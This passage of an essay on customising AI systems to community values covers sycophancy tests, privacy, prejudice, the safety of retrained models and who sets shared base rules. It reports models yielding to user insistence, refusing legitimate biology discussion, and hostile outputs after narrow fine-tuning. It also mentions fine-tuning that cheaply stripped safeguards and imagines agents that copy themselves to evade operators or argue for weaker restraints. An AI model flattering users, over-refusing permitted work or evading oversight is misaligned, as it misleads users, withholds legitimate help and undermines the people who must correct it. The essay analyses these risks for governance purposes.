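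Vishwarupe and colleagues want chatbots to point out conflicts of values, and to change position when a user gives a reason but not when the user merely insists. In a small test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both tended to move towards the user's view without giving good grounds. Both models are now old, and the researchers acknowledge that somebody has to judge which grounds are good. Still, the criticism applies to community customisation, because a school might regard a chatbot tutor that never challenges its pupils as perfectly adapted.

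### Privacy, prejudice and people who can't leave

An AI tutor that knew each pupil's religion, family and medical history could avoid many blunders, but a leak would do lasting harm. Leibo and colleagues recommend measures such as processing data on the user's own device. In their longer paper, they suggest that customisation might remove much of the need for sensitive data, because choosing an app or community already reveals which norms a person expects. A religious school's tutor could assume that pupils come from religious homes. That protects privacy, but the tutor would give the wrong answer to a pupil whose home isn't religious.

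Customisation can also entrench a group's prejudices. Leibo and colleagues give the example of an extremist social network that instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. They don't say whether the base model's provider should prevent this, because they think the answer depends on the circumstances and the law, and that interference by a powerful company might be inappropriate. They hope competition will help, since communities that tolerate discrimination may struggle to attract new members, but an extremist network may attract members because it discriminates.

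The danger is greatest for people with little power inside a community. Suppose a pregnant 15-year-old at the religious school asks the tutor for help, and the tutor's rule is to send her to her parents, who might throw her out. The tutor would be following its community's norms exactly. Leibo and colleagues concede that close ties can make leaving a community too hard. A child can't change schools on her own, and her disapproval will probably count for less than her headteacher's.

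In *Infrastructuring Contestability*, Mayer (2025) proposes giving individuals more power. Communities would write profiles of their values, but each user would decide which profiles to switch on. Nobody has tested this proposal. The girl could choose a different profile and get medical advice. This would protect her by taking control away from the school, and many parents would see that as the imposition customisation was supposed to prevent. Mayer also warns that communities could turn into "value-silos" and that minorities within them need protection.

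### Why adapted systems are harder to restrain

A safety test result applies only to the version tested. If 1,000 schools each updated their AI tutor weekly, they would produce 52,000 versions a year. If one update in 10,000 broke an important safeguard, about five would do so each year, and testers would have to find those five among the rest.

Even a little further training can change a model's behaviour widely. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023) undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with only 10 harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Training on harmless data also weakened its safeguards, though less. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, and it then sometimes gave hostile answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humans. Newer models may be more resistant to these effects, but a school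 that retrains its AI tutor to be stricter about manners can't assume that the rest of its behaviour is unchanged.

Uniform systems have a different weakness, because one fault reaches every school at once. Variety limits the damage when it would take many faulty copies to cause serious harm. A tutor that swears at children, for example, upsets only one school if the others use different tutors. But variety would offer little protection if a single faulty agent could copy itself to other computers and evade its operators. Models adapted from the same base also share its faults, so an ecosystem of them could have both weaknesses.

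The risk also depends on how the model is adapted. If a school only adds written instructions to a model that the provider runs, the provider can still monitor it and switch it off. A retrained model needs new tests. Adding tools can be riskier still, depending on the tools. A calculator doesn't make an AI tutor more dangerous, but the ability to send emails and run programs gives it new ways to do harm. If the school runs its own copy of the model, the provider may be unable to withdraw it.

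Leibo and colleagues offer a partial remedy for the risks of continual adaptation. A system could learn a new norm at once but not act on it until the norm had passed stress tests and safety checks. An AI tutor might then use an outdated and mildly insulting word for another month, but that seems a small harm compared with missing an update that also taught it to hide its mistakes.

Polycentric governance could make systems easier to restrain if each authority can act alone. Suppose the school, the education firm, the provider and the regulator overseeing an AI tutor each have an independent 50 per cent chance of noticing dangerous behaviour in time. The chance that the tutor is stopped is about 94 per cent if any one of them can suspend it, but about 6 per cent if all four must agree. But one offended authority could also shut down a harmless tutor, so the power to act alone would suit brief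 suspensions better than permanent bans.

### When one standard backfires

A single standard for every system would be easier to test, but some people would reject it. A community that found the approved tutor insulting could download an openly available model and remove its safeguards. As an invented example, suppose a system under a strict common standard carries 1 unit of risk, a locally adapted system 2 units, and an unsupervised system 10. If the strict standard drives 20 per cent of users to unsupervised systems and local adaptation drives away only 5 per cent, the average risk is 2.8 under the strict standard and 2.4 under adaptation, so adaptation is safer. If the strict standard drives away only 10 per cent, its average risk falls to 1.9, and it is safer than adaptation. Nobody has measured how many users would leave.

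Safeguards can also hinder legitimate work. Anthis and colleagues had to drop 53 of their 6,000 simulated discussions because models refused to discuss biological research, although the task was only to divide a budget. A biology teacher who met such refusals every day would have good reason to look for a less careful system.

### Who sets the shared base

Leibo and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the provider keeps fundamental safeguards in the base model and communities adapt the rest. This works best if the safeguards are narrow. Rules against helping to build weapons, resisting shutdown or tampering with records would do much to reduce loss-of-control risk and would conflict with few schools' norms for a tutor, and both schools could still keep their own rule on contraception.

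The base is unlikely to stay that narrow. In their longer paper, Leibo and colleagues make the provider responsible for ethical and legal safeguards as well as safety. Mayer's non-negotiable rules include protecting minors and a commitment to ecological sustainability. The two schools already disagree about how to protect minors, so a rule on this in the base would move their dispute from the school board to the company, where neither school has a vote.

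In practice, companies decide which rules their models follow. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that choosing a model's constitution may often amount to a decision by a company's board. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes how the company learns from public feedback when it revises its rules, which leaves the decision with OpenAI. Leibo and colleagues would let governments add rules by law, such as a ban on defamatory speech, and suggest involving affected communities in deciding which adaptations to allow. That would make the provider more accountable, but states would still have to agree on rules for models that people use across borders.

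AI representatives could let far more people help write the base, but they would create a conflict of interest. Anthis and colleagues compared five models as representatives in simulated discussions, and people had the most influence when represented by Claude Opus 5 and the least when represented by Mistral Large. The choice of representative could therefore change the rules. Misaligned representatives might argue for weaker restraints on AI while appearing to speak for the public. Anthis and colleagues recommend using such agents to amplify human input rather than replace it. For rules about shutdown and monitoring, people should at least debate and approve the final text themselves, even if that makes the base slower to change.
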